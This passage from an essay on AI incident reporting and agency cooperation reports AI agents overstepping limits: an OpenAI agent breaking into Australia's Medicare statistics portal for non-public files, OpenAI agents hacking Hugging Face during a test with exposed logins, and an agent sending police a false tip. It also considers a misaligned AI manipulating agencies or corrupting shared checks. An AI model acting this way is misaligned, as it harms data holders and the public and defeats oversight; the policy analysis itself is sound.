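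There is also evidence that agencies cooperate. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes a task force that lets experts from several agencies take part in CAISI's tests. According to the National Law Review, the Justice Department announced its own task force in November to organize its criminal and civil cases involving AI and keep its offices from interfering with one another's investigations.

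Clayton also temporarily runs the White House cyber office, as DiMolfetta reported, so one person now leads three of the offices involved. That could speed up decisions, but the arrangement may end when he gives up one of the posts.

### How long the Medicare warning took

A case in Australia shows how slowly a warning about an AI system can travel. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had an AI agent research public spending on medicine. An agent is a system that carries out many steps without a person directing each one. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

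The dates below come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | – |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | At least 29 |
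| September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all heard | 9 |

More than half of the delay may have passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach, so more willingness to share could not have shortened that part. The company then knew about the breach for about a month without telling the Australian government. When it did, it emailed a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

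The last nine days look routine. Services Australia found the email on a Friday and began checking the claim on Monday. The documents also show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, which suggests that some were already thinking about blame.

The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Officials had initially described its contact with that body's website as normal. Both organizations had traces of the agent, but one would have had to warn the other very quickly to prevent the breach.

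### Which incentives companies share

It is still unclear why OpenAI waited. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI waited because it wanted more information, but Kwon had reason to choose the most forgivable explanation for the delay.

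A company, like an agency, bears only part of the harm its silence causes. It can lose customers and face more regulation if it discloses an incident, much as an agency can lose autonomy if it shares information. The company may also fear looking less safe than a competitor that has kept quiet about similar incidents.

Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy too. Publishing a flaw before the victim has repaired it could help other attackers, just as publishing a report could expose a spy. That is a reason to delay telling the public, but not to delay telling the victim.

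An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, shows how evidence can be split between companies. On July 16, Hugging Face revealed that someone using autonomous AI had hacked it. Nearly a week later, OpenAI said its own agents had carried out the attack during a test, according to MyJoyOnline. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack, but OpenAI had the records that could identify the attacker.

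### Evidence on persuasion and coordination

An AI that tried to widen divisions between agencies would have to persuade their officers. Researchers have found that AI systems can change people's opinions in conversation, but people in an experiment seldom have to check a secret source or defend a decision to suspicious colleagues, as an officer might. Still, a system might not need exceptional persuasive skill, because officers can be fooled by false information that fits what they already believe.

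An AI agent has already sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, according to the Associated Press. The case involved one police force, and nothing suggests that the agent was trying to create a dispute.

The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can work on a large scale. Hugging Face said the agents tried thousands of methods at once, according to MyJoyOnline. They were looking for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had set, and also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other services.

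Trying many methods at once is only weak evidence of coordination, because it does not show that the agents told one another what they had learned. The agents also came from one company and took part in one test. Coordinating with other agents is a different skill from turning human organizations against each other.

### Shared tools and separate agencies

AI tools could also reduce hoarding. A tool might remove details about a source from a report in seconds, or alert two agencies that they are investigating the same person without showing either the other's files. This would make sharing easier and less risky, though it would not make an agency willing to give a rival the credit.

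If every agency used the same tool, its mistakes could mislead all of them at once. A misaligned tool would be worse, because it could influence both the reports and the checks on them. Agencies with different tools and sources would be harder to deceive together. The quarrel over Anthropic may have reduced this risk by leading the Pentagon and the NSA to rely on different companies, although models from different companies may share some faults.

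Agencies can get some of the benefits of both sharing and independent analysis by pooling their evidence and using different AI models to interpret it separately, as they can with human analysts.

### Whether reporting rules would change behavior

The most common proposal is to require companies to report incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support this. Australia's government plans to legislate tougher reporting rules and penalties, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays a report by the broadcaster ABC. Australian officials thought OpenAI had probably not broken existing law.

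Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company D in lost trust. If it stays silent, there is a chance d that someone finds out, and it then loses D anyway and pays a penalty F. A company that considers only these costs reports the incident when

d(D + F) > D

If D is 10 and d is 1 in 5, the penalty must exceed 40. If d rises to 1 in 2, a penalty above 10 is enough. A reporting deadline will therefore be more effective if outsiders have a good chance of discovering what a company has concealed.

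Outside evaluators could raise that chance, but the Associated Press notes that companies can limit evaluators' access or do without their evaluations. The US government mainly relies on a voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September, and it hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

A duty to report known incidents could also discourage a company from looking for them. In the Medicare case, the duty would not have applied during the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. A stronger rule would require companies to monitor their agents and keep records that an inspector could check.

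If reporting rules let a company choose which agency to tell, that agency gains information its rivals lack and has the usual reasons to keep it. Sending each report to the standards institute's center, the NSA, Homeland Security and the FBI at the same time would remove that advantage, but more people could then leak it. One agency would still need clear responsibility for acting on each report, since dozens of people read the CIA's cables about al-Mihdhar without making sure that he was on the watchlist.
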